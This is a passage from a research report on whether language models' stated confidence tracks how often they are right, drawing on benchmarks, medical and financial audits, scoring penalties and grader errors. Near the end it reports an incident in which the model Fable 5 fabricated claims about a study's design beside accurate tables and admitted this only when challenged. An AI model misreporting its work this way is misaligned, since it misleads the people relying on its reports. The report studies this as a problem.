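| Claude Sonnet 5 | Agreement of three more answers | 0.148 | 0.144 | 0.790 |

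The percentage given with the answer did well for both models, even though it requires no extra queries. DeepSeek's later judgements separated right from wrong answers nearly as well but were too cautious, averaging 77.6% when 90.9% of its answers were right. Agreement with extra answers was the worst at separating right from wrong, partly because the models repeated their mistakes. All three extra answers agreed with the original in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight.

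With so few errors, the gap between 0.92 and 0.96 could easily be due to chance. The finding that agreement performed poorly is more credible, because it appeared in both models and has a known cause. Averaging agreement with the stated percentage did not reliably help.

### A confidence that never moves

The ranking of these methods reversed in a much smaller model. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (August 2026) audited the roughly 3-billion-parameter on-device model that Apple offers to outside developers. The model's stated confidence on factual questions averaged 98.8% and hardly varied. Its AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than chance, and its ECE was 70 points. Of the model's factual answers, 67.9% were both wrong and stated with at least 80% confidence.

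The ECE, which looks like the worst of these results, depends partly on how hard the questions are. If a model states 99% every time, its ECE is 99% minus its accuracy, so it will look badly calibrated on hard questions and well calibrated on easy ones, even though it states the same confidence on both. The same arithmetic affects Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions whose results also include calibration error. Kalai and colleagues note that, as of mid-2025, all reported accuracies on it were below 30% and most models had calibration errors above 70%.

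Pandey and colleagues therefore treat the AUROC as the more meaningful result. Three open models of similar size, from the Gemma, Llama and Ministral families, scored between 0.47 and 0.52, so their stated percentages, like those of Apple's model, did not help to identify errors. Other visible features of the Apple model's answers were little better. A classifier using 15 features, including length, hedging and stated confidence, reached an AUROC of 0.55.

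On free-form TriviaQA questions, repeated sampling worked better than stated confidence for Apple's model. Agreement among five samples had an AUROC of 0.749, while stated confidence had 0.529, which is close to chance. Meyer and colleagues found similar AUROCs for agreement in DeepSeek Flash (0.765) and Sonnet 5 (0.790). The models differed mainly in their stated percentages, which were informative in the two larger models but not in Apple's small one. The studies used different questions and numbers of samples, so the similar AUROCs for agreement may be partly luck.

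A tester can also check what a user would gain by acting on the signal. When Pandey and colleagues withheld answers on which the five samples disagreed, accuracy on a set of 103 factual questions rose from 42.7% to 82.8%, but the model answered only 28.2% of the questions. A report that gives accuracy after withholding answers should also give the share of questions answered, known as *coverage*. For example, Varied would reach 82.5% accuracy at 80% coverage if the operator discarded the diagnoses it gave with 60% confidence.

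### How the question changes the confidence

Rewording a request for confidence can change the confidence a model states, even when its answer stays the same. Meyer and colleagues kept each model's answers fixed and asked about them in two ways. They asked for the probability that an answer was correct, on a scale from 0 to 100, and for the probability that it was incorrect, which they subtracted from 1.

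The confidence levels moved by 4 to 8 points on average from the original true-or-false judgements. Between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 80%, so an application that showed only answers above that level would have shown users a different set. The new wording raised DeepSeek's AUROC from 0.920 to 0.944, but both versions lowered Sonnet's, to 0.927 and 0.909. Part of Sonnet's change may be ordinary variation between runs, because the researchers could not control the randomness of its output through its service.

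The testing company Artificial Analysis includes a related check in an index for models that make decisions. It tests whether a model's decision stays consistent when someone reorders or rewords the options, or negates the question.

A model's stated confidence depends more on whose answer it is judging than on the wording. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave six open models multiple-choice questions, each with one of its four options presented as the answer. They placed that answer either in the model's own earlier turn or in the user's message, then asked the model how likely it was to be right. The models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own, by an average of 15.8 points with P(True), 18.1 with percentages and 26.8 with verbal levels. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with gaps of 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points respectively.

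Only one of the four options can be right, so the confidence levels for each question should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, they added up to between roughly 135% and 243% when the answers appeared to come from the user, and between roughly 198% and 315% when the answers appeared to be the model's own. At 315%, the average confidence per option is nearly 79%, although only a quarter of the options are right.

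The set-up may exaggerate the problem, because it attributes to the model three wrong options for every right one, including many it would never have chosen. But the bias also appeared on questions without answer options, with average gaps of 7.5, 16.5 and 19.6 points. Models' well-known tendency to agree with users would have had the opposite effect, making them more confident in the user's answers.

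An operator can test a model's confidence about why the pump tripped by asking separately how likely it is that the cause was a clogged strainer, a worn bearing, an electrical fault or a closed valve. If the model gives each of them 70%, the total is 280%, so at least some of the numbers must be wrong. The operator can see this before anyone opens the pump, but could not see it from a single percentage.

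### Errors in the answer key

When an answer key wrongly marks a correct answer as an error, the model's confidence in that answer looks like overconfidence. Meyer and colleagues initially marked answers by matching them against TriviaQA's lists of accepted answers, then checked every apparent error by hand. The matching had rejected "Hazell" because the key listed "James Hazell". The key also listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, but the model's answer of eight was correct.

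Of DeepSeek's 14 apparent errors, four were right answers and one was on a question the researchers dropped from the test, about the disputed origin of French fries. Of Sonnet's 12, three were right answers and one was on the same question. These made up about a third of the apparent errors, and correcting for them raised accuracy from 86% to 90.9% for DeepSeek and from 88% to 91.9% for Sonnet.

Each label affects the scores enough that even a few wrong ones matter. If four of Varied's 14 errors at 95% confidence were actually right answers, correcting their labels would, with no change in the model's behaviour, lower its ECE from 0.10 to 0.06 and its Brier score from 0.176 to 0.140, and raise its AUROC from 0.605 to 0.649.

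The researchers checked by hand only the answers marked wrong, so they would have missed any wrong answers that the answer key accepted. Such a check can raise the measured accuracy but not lower it. A fairer audit would also sample the answers marked right.

Judge models make labelling errors too. In a smaller test, Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek write 100 claims about 20 people and state its confidence in each claim, then had Sonnet 5 compare the claims with Wikipedia. Sonnet labelled 20 claims as contradicted, but the researchers overturned 15 of those labels. DeepSeek's average confidence was 83.0% for the five claims still labelled as contradicted and 91.9% for the supported ones. Five errors are too few to measure calibration, and the original 20 labels would have made DeepSeek look much worse.

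Pandey and colleagues also marked factual answers by matching text, so some answers they counted as errors by Apple's model may have been correct but worded differently. Corrections of three or four points, like those on TriviaQA, would leave most of a 70-point gap. For accurate models, though, marking errors of that size can account for a large part of the apparent overconfidence.

Test developers have started to revise their answer keys. Google's revision of SimpleQA removed very similar questions, balanced the topics and made the answer key more accurate, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*.

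### Setting a price on errors

How confident a model should be before it answers depends on what an error costs. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *L* points and abstaining scores 0. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering earns on average:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

This is above zero when *p* + *pL* > *L*, so answering pays only if:

*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*)

With no penalty for a wrong answer, the confidence threshold for answering is 0 and any guess is worthwhile, which is why accuracy scoring rewards guessing. A penalty of 1 raises the threshold to 50%, a penalty of 3 to 75% and a penalty of 9 to 90%. Yang and Wang used the penalty of 9 in one of their engineering prompts.

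Rearranging the formula gives a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for a threshold *t*. The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold. The correct penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3, as in the *Nature* version. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of about 67%.

Applying the rule to the two invented models shows why no single measure can determine which is better. In the table, the operator is assumed to accept a diagnosis only when its stated confidence exceeds the threshold.

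| Penalty | Threshold | Varied's total | Flat's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 56 | 56 |
| 3 | 75% | 24 | 12 |
| 9 | 90% | −60 | 0 |

At a penalty of 3, the operator rejects Varied's 60% diagnoses and avoids eight errors, so Varied is worth twice as much as Flat. At a penalty of 9, the operator accepts Varied's 95% diagnoses, 14 of which are wrong, and would do better to ignore the model. Flat does no harm at this penalty because its stated confidence of 78% is below the threshold.

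The Brier score summarises this kind of comparison over every possible threshold. In an equivalent form of the scoring, a right answer scores 1, abstaining scores *t* and a wrong answer scores 0. A right answer stated at confidence *f* loses 1 − *t* whenever the threshold is above *f*, because the operator rejects it. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, that loss is (1 − *f*)²/2. A wrong answer loses *t* whenever the threshold is below *f*, which averages *f*²/2. The average loss is therefore half the Brier score. The Brier score weights every threshold equally, although an operator deciding whether to restart a pump has only one in mind.

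### Telling the model the penalty

Many tests penalize wrong answers without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues argue that this leaves the right level of caution unclear, and propose *open rubrics*, which state the scoring in the question. A model that adjusts its caution properly to the stated penalty should do well at every penalty.

Researchers tried this in February 2026 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple way to reduce hallucination. Each model answered every question twice, then judged whether the answers were consistent. If they were, it gave the first answer; otherwise it abstained.

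When no rubric was stated, this check removed many errors but also some right answers. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the difference between each model's published scores at penalties of 0 and 1.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
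| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check reduced GPT-5's errors by about 30 points, but it also reduced accuracy by 7 points, which would lower the model's place on an accuracy leaderboard.

Stating the penalty helped. With a penalty of 1, the average scores per question were:

| Model | Penalty not stated | Penalty stated | Penalty stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
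| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

In all but one case, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but they still did not abstain enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so a model that answered "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher.

A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers the models chose to give were right, although the instructions made answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 75%. At a penalty of 9, fewer than 90% were right. This behaviour is evidence of overconfidence that doesn't rely on a stated percentage, which a change of wording could shift.

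Kalai and colleagues conclude that open rubrics encourage developers to adopt the check, because it improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. But abstaining is pointless when the penalty is zero, so the researchers replaced the check in that case with a prompt that picked the better of the two answers. The small gains in accuracy there (from 0.71 to 0.73 for Gemini, for example) came from a second attempt, not from greater caution.

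Errors in the answer key affect scores more as the penalty grows. At a penalty of 9, marking a right answer as wrong changes its score from +1 to −9, so if this happened on 2% of the questions, the average score would fall by 0.2. The experiment used the original SimpleQA questions, not Google's corrected set.

Stating a penalty also makes the test less like ordinary use, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. The pump operator won't attach a scoring rule to the question. A model that abstains correctly when told the threshold is 90% may still guess when it isn't given one, and only a test without a stated scoring rule can detect this.

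### Current standings with a penalty

In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a benchmark that grades answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted. They described the ideal model as one that doesn't attempt questions when it isn't confident. This grading could have discouraged guessing from the start, but developers have often quoted only the accuracy, which counts a wrong answer the same as no attempt.

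Artificial Analysis' AA-Omniscience benchmark penalizes wrong answers in its headline score. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current version has 3,000 private questions on subjects including health, law, engineering and software, and models answer them in their own words without tools. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, equal to the credit for a right one. Declining a question scores 0, and the net score runs from −100 to 100.

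*AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that only three frontier models scored above zero when the benchmark first appeared in November 2025. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%. Of the questions it didn't get right, Grok 4 answered 64% incorrectly and GPT-5 81%, although both could have declined to answer. GPT-5 therefore gave more wrong answers than right ones.

Models have improved a great deal since then. In autumn 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a score of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. These standings predate Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon. The comparison with 2025 probably understates the progress, because the October 2026 revision removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. The revision also corrected ambiguous or erroneous questions (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

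The leader on net score did not have the highest accuracy. Fable 5.1 did, with 68%, so its net score of 46 implies that about 22% of its answers were wrong. Carbon gave wrong answers to only 11% of the questions it failed to get right. Together with its net score, this implies about 59% right and 5% wrong. The same answers can be scored at other penalties:

| Model | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
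|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 54 | 45 | 18 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 46 | 2 | −130 |

Fable 5.1 is the better choice if errors are not penalized, and Carbon is better at any of the penalties shown. The figures are approximate and hold only if each model would give the same answers whatever the penalty. Fable 5.1 might decline many more questions if a prompt stated a penalty of 9.

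Artificial Analysis also ranks models by *hallucination rate*, which it defines as wrong answers divided by all replies that were not fully right. A model can keep this rate low by declining to answer nearly every question. In the standings for *AA-Omniscience*, the earlier version of the benchmark, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A user choosing a model also needs the accuracy or the net score.

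The benchmark now counts towards the company's general ranking of models, with a weight of 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucination. A developer can therefore raise a model's overall position by teaching it to decline questions it would get wrong. Most of the leaderboards that Kalai and colleagues examined in 2025 gave no credit for declining.

These scores test whether a model answers or declines at the right times, without using its stated confidence. A model can therefore score well while claiming 95% confidence in everything it says.

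## Do stated confidence levels track correctness in safety-relevant work?

Someone who can't check every answer may want to check only the ones a model seems unsure about. This catches most errors if the model gives most of its wrong answers lower confidence than its right ones. Some models' confidence percentages are informative enough to help with this, while others hardly vary. In a September 2026 test on financial documents, checking only the answers below 90% confidence would have caught 15% to 84% of the errors, depending on the model.

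### Too confident on hard questions, too cautious on easy ones

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, May 2026) tested 11 models using a preregistered analysis. The models included GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1; newer models have since replaced all five. On average, the 11 models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. If every question counts equally, the study's per-model figures give lower averages, about 81% and 72%, but the same 9-point gap.

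That average hides a change of direction. The figures below are averages over the 11 models, calculated from the published results.

| Question set | Questions | Right | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science quiz (SciQ) | 995 | 96% | 91% |
| Reading comprehension (SAT) | 173 | 94% | 82% |
| True-or-false trivia (BoolQ) | 2,503 | 82% | 92% |
| Logic puzzles (LSAT) | 86 | 59% | 84% |
| Guessing ages at death (LifeEval) | 751 | 53% | 61% |
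| Judging supplied answers, about half of them false (HaluEval) | 1,790 | 52% | 69% |

The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the rest, most of all on the logic puzzles. Psychologists have known of the same pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the *hard-easy effect*.

How hard a task is depends on the model. DeepSeek-R1, o3 and two Gemini 2.5 models solved more than 95% of the logic puzzles, and none was overconfident by more than 5 points. The other seven models solved between 29% and 45% of the same puzzles but stated average confidence of 64% to 90%.

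Question sets differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary difficulty alone. For example, the model guesses the age at death of an American man who has reached 25, then states the probability that its guess is within 5 years of the truth. US life tables supply the real probability for any guess. Widening the margin from 1 year to 20 makes the task easier. With a margin of 1 year, the models stated 34.2% confidence on average when the real probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5% when it was 92.0%.

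The five models marketed as reasoning models adjusted their confidence much better than the other six. Their stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the real probability, compared with 0.48 for the others. Claude Haiku 3 hardly adjusted, so its overconfidence rose by almost a point for every point of added difficulty. Some models may have memorised the life tables. A judge model found strong signs of this in more than 70% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it found such signs in only one of Claude Sonnet 3.7's 751 answers, and that model's calibration error was also low, at 0.04.

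### How noise alone can produce the pattern

Michael and colleagues explain the hard-easy effect by treating confidence as a noisy signal of accuracy. In an invented example of how noise alone can produce the effect, a model diagnoses equal numbers of easy pump faults, which it gets right 95% of the time, and hard ones, which it gets right 45% of the time. It correctly identifies whether a fault is easy or hard in 80% of cases.

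When a fault looks easy to the model, its chance of being right is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 45% = 85%. When a fault looks hard, the chance is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 45% = 55%. If the model states these figures as its confidence, it is perfectly calibrated.

A researcher who knows which faults are actually hard sorts the answers by difficulty. On the easy faults, the model's average confidence is 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 55% = 79%, 16 points below its accuracy of 95%. On the hard ones, its average confidence is 61%, 16 points above its accuracy of 45%. The model looks too cautious on easy faults and too confident on hard ones, even though it has used what it can detect as well as possible. If it could recognise the kind of fault only 60% of the time, both gaps would grow to 24 points.

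This kind of noise does not raise average confidence, which stays at 70% in the example, the same as average accuracy. Something else must therefore cause an overall excess of 9 points. The test may have too many hard questions for the model's usual level of confidence, or the model may state too much confidence everywhere, perhaps because human raters prefer answers that sound sure. A failure to recognise difficulty also does not fully explain the LifeEval results, since the prompt gives the margin of error and the model only has to take it into account.

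Good calibration on an ordinary exam is weak evidence of good calibration on unusual cases. If a plant operator asks a model only about the faults the plant's own engineers can't explain, the model will probably be more overconfident than it was in the tests behind its published scores.

Ghosh and Panday (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, compare a similar pattern to the tendency of less competent people to overrate themselves. They gave four models 1,500 questions from each of four collections. Kimi K2 stated 95.7% confidence on average and was right 23.3% of the time, while Claude Haiku 4.5 stated 86.0% and was right 75.4% of the time. There are good reasons to doubt these numbers. Kimi K2 scored 6.6% on a test with four options per question, where blind guessing would score 25%, so the scoring program probably misread many of its answers. They also report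 a standard deviation of 41.0 for Haiku's confidence, but with a mean of 86.0 on a scale from 0 to 100 it can't exceed 34.7, so some of the recorded values must lie outside the scale.

### Medical exams and X-rays

*Across Generations, Sizes, and Types, Large Language Models Poorly Report Self-Confidence*, by Naderi, Safavi-Naini and colleagues, is the widest medical comparison, covering 48 models and 300 questions in the style of a gastroenterology board exam. Every model estimated its own certainty poorly. Even the three best calibrated, o1-preview, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were substantially overconfident, with Brier scores of 0.15 to 0.20 and AUROCs of about 0.6. An earlier version of the paper appeared in March 2025 as *Self-Reported Confidence of Large Language Models in Gastroenterology*.

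The best of those Brier scores are about what the models would have got by stating the same well-chosen confidence for every answer, if their accuracy was similar to that in a related benchmark. In that benchmark, *Benchmarking proprietary and open-source language and vision-language models for gastroenterology clinical reasoning*, o1-preview got 82.0% of questions right and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 74.0%. A model that is right 82% of the time and states 82% confidence for every answer has a Brier score of 0.82 × 0.18 = 0.148. At 74%, the score is 0.192.

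An AUROC of 0.6 is also too low for deciding what to check. Varied, the invented model from the previous section, had almost the same AUROC. An operator who checked only the 20% of its diagnoses that had low confidence would have missed 14 of its 22 errors.

GPT-4o did better on more general questions. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (2025) tested it and several smaller or older models on 2,487 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o's stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.10 and a calibration error below 10%. Phi-3-Mini did worst, with a Brier score of 0.42 and a calibration error above 40%. Assigning 50% to every answer would score 0.25, so taking Phi-3-Mini's percentages at face value was worse than ignoring them. All the models tended to be overconfident.

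Among newer models, GPT-5's average stated confidence was close to its accuracy on the unaltered exam questions used by Tahermazandarani and colleagues. That average doesn't show whether GPT-5 gave lower confidence to its wrong answers, which a doctor would need to know when choosing which answers to look up.

With images, the percentages of three older models carried almost no information. *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro whether X-rays of children's wrists showed a fracture, and how confident they were from 0 to 100. The 2,298 predictions gave these averages:

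| Model | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.1 | 65.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 79.0 | 79.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.0 | 90.0 |

Gemini stated a confidence of exactly 90 for 99.4% of the images. The researchers also combined each answer with its confidence into a single score for how likely a fracture was. That score separated X-rays with and without fractures no better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.52. A radiologist could not have used any of these numbers to decide which images to read first.

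### A negative correlation in Arabic and English

In *Cross-Lingual Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models for Arabic Medical Tasks* (2026), Abouzahir, Ma and colleagues conclude that the models' more confident predictions were less accurate on average. They gave Arabic medical exam questions, and machine translations of them into English, to open models including DeepSeek-V3.2, Llama 3.3 70B and three others whose confidence they could analyse. Accuracy ranged from 34% to 62% in Arabic and from 53% to 63% in English. The correlation between stated confidence and accuracy was −0.56 in Arabic and −0.50 in English.

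The study does not state whether it calculated the correlation between confidence and accuracy over single answers, groups of answers or models, and the choice can reverse the result. If the negative correlation held for single answers, a doctor should trust a model most when it states the least confidence. But suppose that model A is right 80% of the time, and states 80% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Model B is right 40% of the time, and states 95% when it is right and 85% when it is wrong. The more confident model is less accurate, even though within each model the higher confidence level always accompanies a right answer.

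Studies in this field often compare models with one another. For example, *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 1,965 questions and correlated each model's mean confidence in its correct answers with its overall accuracy. Such a correlation helps users choose a model but can't tell them which of its answers to check.

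The Arabic correlation also seems too large to describe single answers. Ghosh and Panday's correlations for individual answers were between 0.01 and 0.18, and average confidence in the wrist X-ray study hardly differed between right and wrong predictions. If the Arabic figure compares the five models, it is weak evidence, because a correlation across only five points must be beyond about ±0.88 to be statistically significant. The study shows that confidence was an unreliable guide across these models, but it doesn't establish that less confident answers are better.

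Reading the explanations would not have been a reliable way to judge the answers either. When Abouzahir and colleagues asked models to explain before answering, the models often wrote a medically plausible explanation and then picked the wrong option. DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy in English fell from 62.9% to 45.9%, although a 70-token limit may have cut off some of its replies.

These medical figures are hard to compare because researchers ask for confidence in different ways. *Reasoning‐optimised large language models reach near‐expert accuracy on board‐style orthopaedic exams*, a 2025 test on 702 questions, placed the model's answer in the model's own earlier turn, then asked the model how sure it was. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that this arrangement raises stated confidence.

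### Climate statements and research papers

Models can also be tested against the confidence levels that scientists sometimes attach to their own findings. The IPCC, the UN's climate panel, labels many statements in its reports as having low, medium, high or very high confidence, based on the evidence and how far experts agree. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, removed the labels from 300 such statements and asked models to restore them.

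Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same confidence label as the experts for 48.7% of the statements, compared with 36.2% for three educated people who were not climate experts. Guessing would give about 25%. Most models overestimated the experts' confidence, especially for statements labelled low or medium. Gemini 2.5 Flash's overestimate grew from 6% with no reasoning to 21.3% with a reasoning budget of 384 tokens. Its accuracy was lowest, at 35.7%, with a budget of 768 tokens.

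This test measures whether a model can identify how certain a field is, but the models never stated how confident they were in the labels they chose. A model could fail the test and still be well calibrated if it gave each label with 49% confidence. The result still matters for explanations because a model that mistakes a tentative finding for an established one will state it too firmly, as happened when models strengthened the claims in their sources.

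With a search tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose to 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues take this as a sign that access to evidence matters more than reasoning. However, the reports are public and print the label in brackets at the end of the sentence, so the model may often have found the exact sentence and its label. The figure therefore probably overstates how much search would help with a new question.

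Extracting facts from research papers is closer to everyday technical work. *Automating data extraction in meta-research* (2026) had five models extract details from published psychology studies and state a confidence for each. The Brier scores were 0.064 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.086 for both Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.2, 0.093 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.112 for GPT-5 mini. These are better than the gastroenterology scores, but the models' ranking mostly follows their accuracy. A model that was right 93% of the time and always stated 93% confidence would score 0.065, so a low Brier score alone doesn't show that a researcher could use the confidence levels to find wrong entries.

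### Financial documents, clean and buried

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) reports a September 2026 audit of six leading models doing the work of a junior financial analyst. The models worked from a synthetic folder of company filings, credit memos, committee minutes and investment mandates. The 41 questions were each meant to take two to five linked look-ups. For example, one asked whether a fund could add to a holding, which required finding the fund's current value and the clause in its mandate that limits how much it may hold.

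The models searched the folder with ordinary software tools and had to return an answer, a confidence from 0 to 100 and a list of the files they used. The folder held only the documents needed for the answer in the clean condition, and everything else as well in the buried condition. Each model attempted each question three times per condition. Five of the six models also took a simple quiz on reading charts, giving 102 answers each.

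The table gives average stated confidence, then the percentage of correct answers. The averages for the folder combine Sánchez's published confidence groups and leave out the few answers without a confidence number.

| Model | Chart quiz | Clean folder | Buried folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 97.9 / 97.1 | 98.5 / 82.9 | 97.7 / 78.9 |
| Fable 5 | 89.3 / 97.1 | 91.8 / 89.4 | 88.2 / 80.5 |
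| GLM-5.3 | not tested | 91.5 / 89.4 | 88.9 / 81.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.9 / 96.1 | 92.4 / 87.0 | 85.1 / 74.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 97.8 / 84.3 | 99.9 / 85.2 | 93.8 / 72.8 |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 93.6 / 95.1 | 95.6 / 82.9 | 94.5 / 74.0 |

The hard-easy effect is clear in these newer models. Fable 5, Qwen3.8-Max and Muse-Spark were underconfident on the charts and overconfident on the buried folder. GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence throughout, which made it look almost perfectly calibrated on the charts and badly overconfident on the folder. Gemini was overconfident even on the charts, because it misread about a third of the simplest ones.

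Sánchez concentrates on answers with a stated confidence of 90 or above, which made up most of the total. GPT-5.6-sol's confidence in these answers averaged about 98% in both conditions, but 82.9% were correct with the clean folder and 81.4% with the buried one. Fable 5 was nearly calibrated with the clean folder, with an average confidence of 94.5% and 94.8% of answers correct. It was mildly overconfident with the buried folder, with an average confidence of 93.5% and 88.9% correct.

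The audit counts a wrong answer as "confident wrong" if the model gave it freely, before its search budget ran out, whatever confidence it stated. GPT-5.6-sol's confident-wrong rate fell from 17.1% to 9.8% when the evidence was buried, even though it made more errors. This is because it ran out of budget on a fifth of the questions, and the measure excludes answers the model was then forced to give. Fable 5 was forced to answer 55% of the time.

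### Which answers would the analyst need to check?

Sánchez's published counts show what would happen if an analyst checked every answer from the buried folder that had a confidence below 90 or no number, and accepted the rest.

| Model | Answers to check | Errors found | Errors among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 47 of 123 | 27 of 32 | 5 of 76 (7%) |
| GLM-5.3 | 38 of 123 | 17 of 24 | 7 of 85 (8%) |
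| Fable 5 | 41 of 122 | 18 of 27 | 9 of 81 (11%) |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 5 of 123 | 4 of 26 | 22 of 118 (19%) |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 20 of 123 | 19 of 40 | 21 of 103 (20%) |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 22 of 123 | 10 of 32 | 22 of 101 (22%) |

Sánchez writes that the models state the same confidence whether they are right or wrong. This fairly describes GPT-5.6-sol, but not Qwen3.8-Max. An analyst who used stated confidence to choose 38% of Qwen's answers to check would find 84% of its errors, compared with about 38% if the answers were chosen at random. Qwen made more errors in total than GPT-5.6-sol, but its remaining answers would be considerably safer after this check.

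Whether they would be safe enough depends on how much an error would cost the fund. Under the scoring rule in the previous section, accepting answers unchecked is worthwhile only if the loss from a wrong answer, divided by the saving from a right one, is less than the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. That ratio is about 14 for Qwen's accepted answers (71 right, 5 wrong) and about 4 for GPT-5.6-sol's (96 right, 22 wrong). If buying a forbidden security costs the fund a hundred times what a correct answer saves, the analyst has to check every answer from both models.

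With the clean folder, GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini stated at least 90% confidence for every answer, so the same rule would have found none of GPT-5.6-sol's 21 errors or Gemini's 18. A higher cut-off, such as 99%, might separate errors from correct answers better, but the published confidence groups are too broad to check this. The results also rest on only 41 questions, and three attempts at the same question are not independent.

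In the buried condition, the six models tended to fail on the same questions. The average correlation between pairs of models was 0.43, or 0.21 after a provisional rescoring. If someone asks another company's model instead of checking by hand, agreement between the two models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent analysts.

### How the grader changed the result

The rescoring matters for all of these figures because the program that marked the answers rejected some correct ones. It searched each answer for the expected text or number, so it could reject "$8.4M" when the key had "$8.4 million", or a date written in a different format.

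After freezing the results, Sánchez audited the grader by reviewing 84 answers without knowing which model had written them or how the grader had marked them. Sánchez confirmed all 39 sampled verdicts on which the grader and an automated re-marking agreed. The re-marking had changed another 34 verdicts from fail to pass, and Sánchez agreed with 30 of those changes. Two of the 41 questions were faulty. For a third question, the marking required a detail that the question didn't ask for. Only three of the six models happened to include that detail, which created a difference between models unrelated to their ability.

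Under the original marking, the buried condition had 167 wrong answers with a stated confidence, and 120 of them (72%) had a confidence of 80 or more. Under the provisional rescoring, that share fell to about 50%. Unless the rescoring also added new errors at low confidence, roughly 70 of the 120 highly confident errors must no longer have counted as errors, either because the answers were right or because the questions were faulty.

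Grading errors therefore probably explain much of the apparent overconfidence. GPT-5.6-sol's gap between 98% and 82% may be too large, and the accepted answers may contain fewer errors than the table above shows. Sánchez does not publish recalculated confidence groups, so the audit does not show how much each model would improve. The re-marking was also too lenient in 4 of the 34 cases, so the true share is probably between 50% and 72%. Confident errors remained common under every scoring method Sánchez tried.

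### Accurate tables with invented explanations

While helping Sánchez write the paper, Fable 5 produced an example of the problem the paper is about. In a coding session on 3 September 2026, its replies combined accurate tables from the experiment's result files with unsupported claims about the study's design. It wrongly described one script as the generator of the hardest questions, and it asserted that the paper had no test with long chains of look-ups. It also forecast in detail what hostile reviewers would attack, based on a set of models it had not checked.

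Sánchez became suspicious because parts of the model's account of the design were inconsistent with each other, and then checked the source documents. When challenged, the model said the tables were real but admitted to fabrications.

The tables were correct and easy to verify, which made the explanation beside them seem more credible. Sánchez reports no difference in tone between the tables and the explanation. A single confidence percentage for the whole reply would not have helped, because it would have averaged over true figures and false claims. Someone relying on such a reply needs a confidence level, or preferably a source, for each claim.

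This is one incident with one model, so it doesn't show how often such fabrications happen. It also isn't strictly a calibration failure, because the model didn't state a numerical confidence. The model wrote that it had invented the statements to sound complete, but an explanation after the fact is weak evidence of what produced the text, as with its account of adding 36 and 59.

### Are models most confident when they fabricate?

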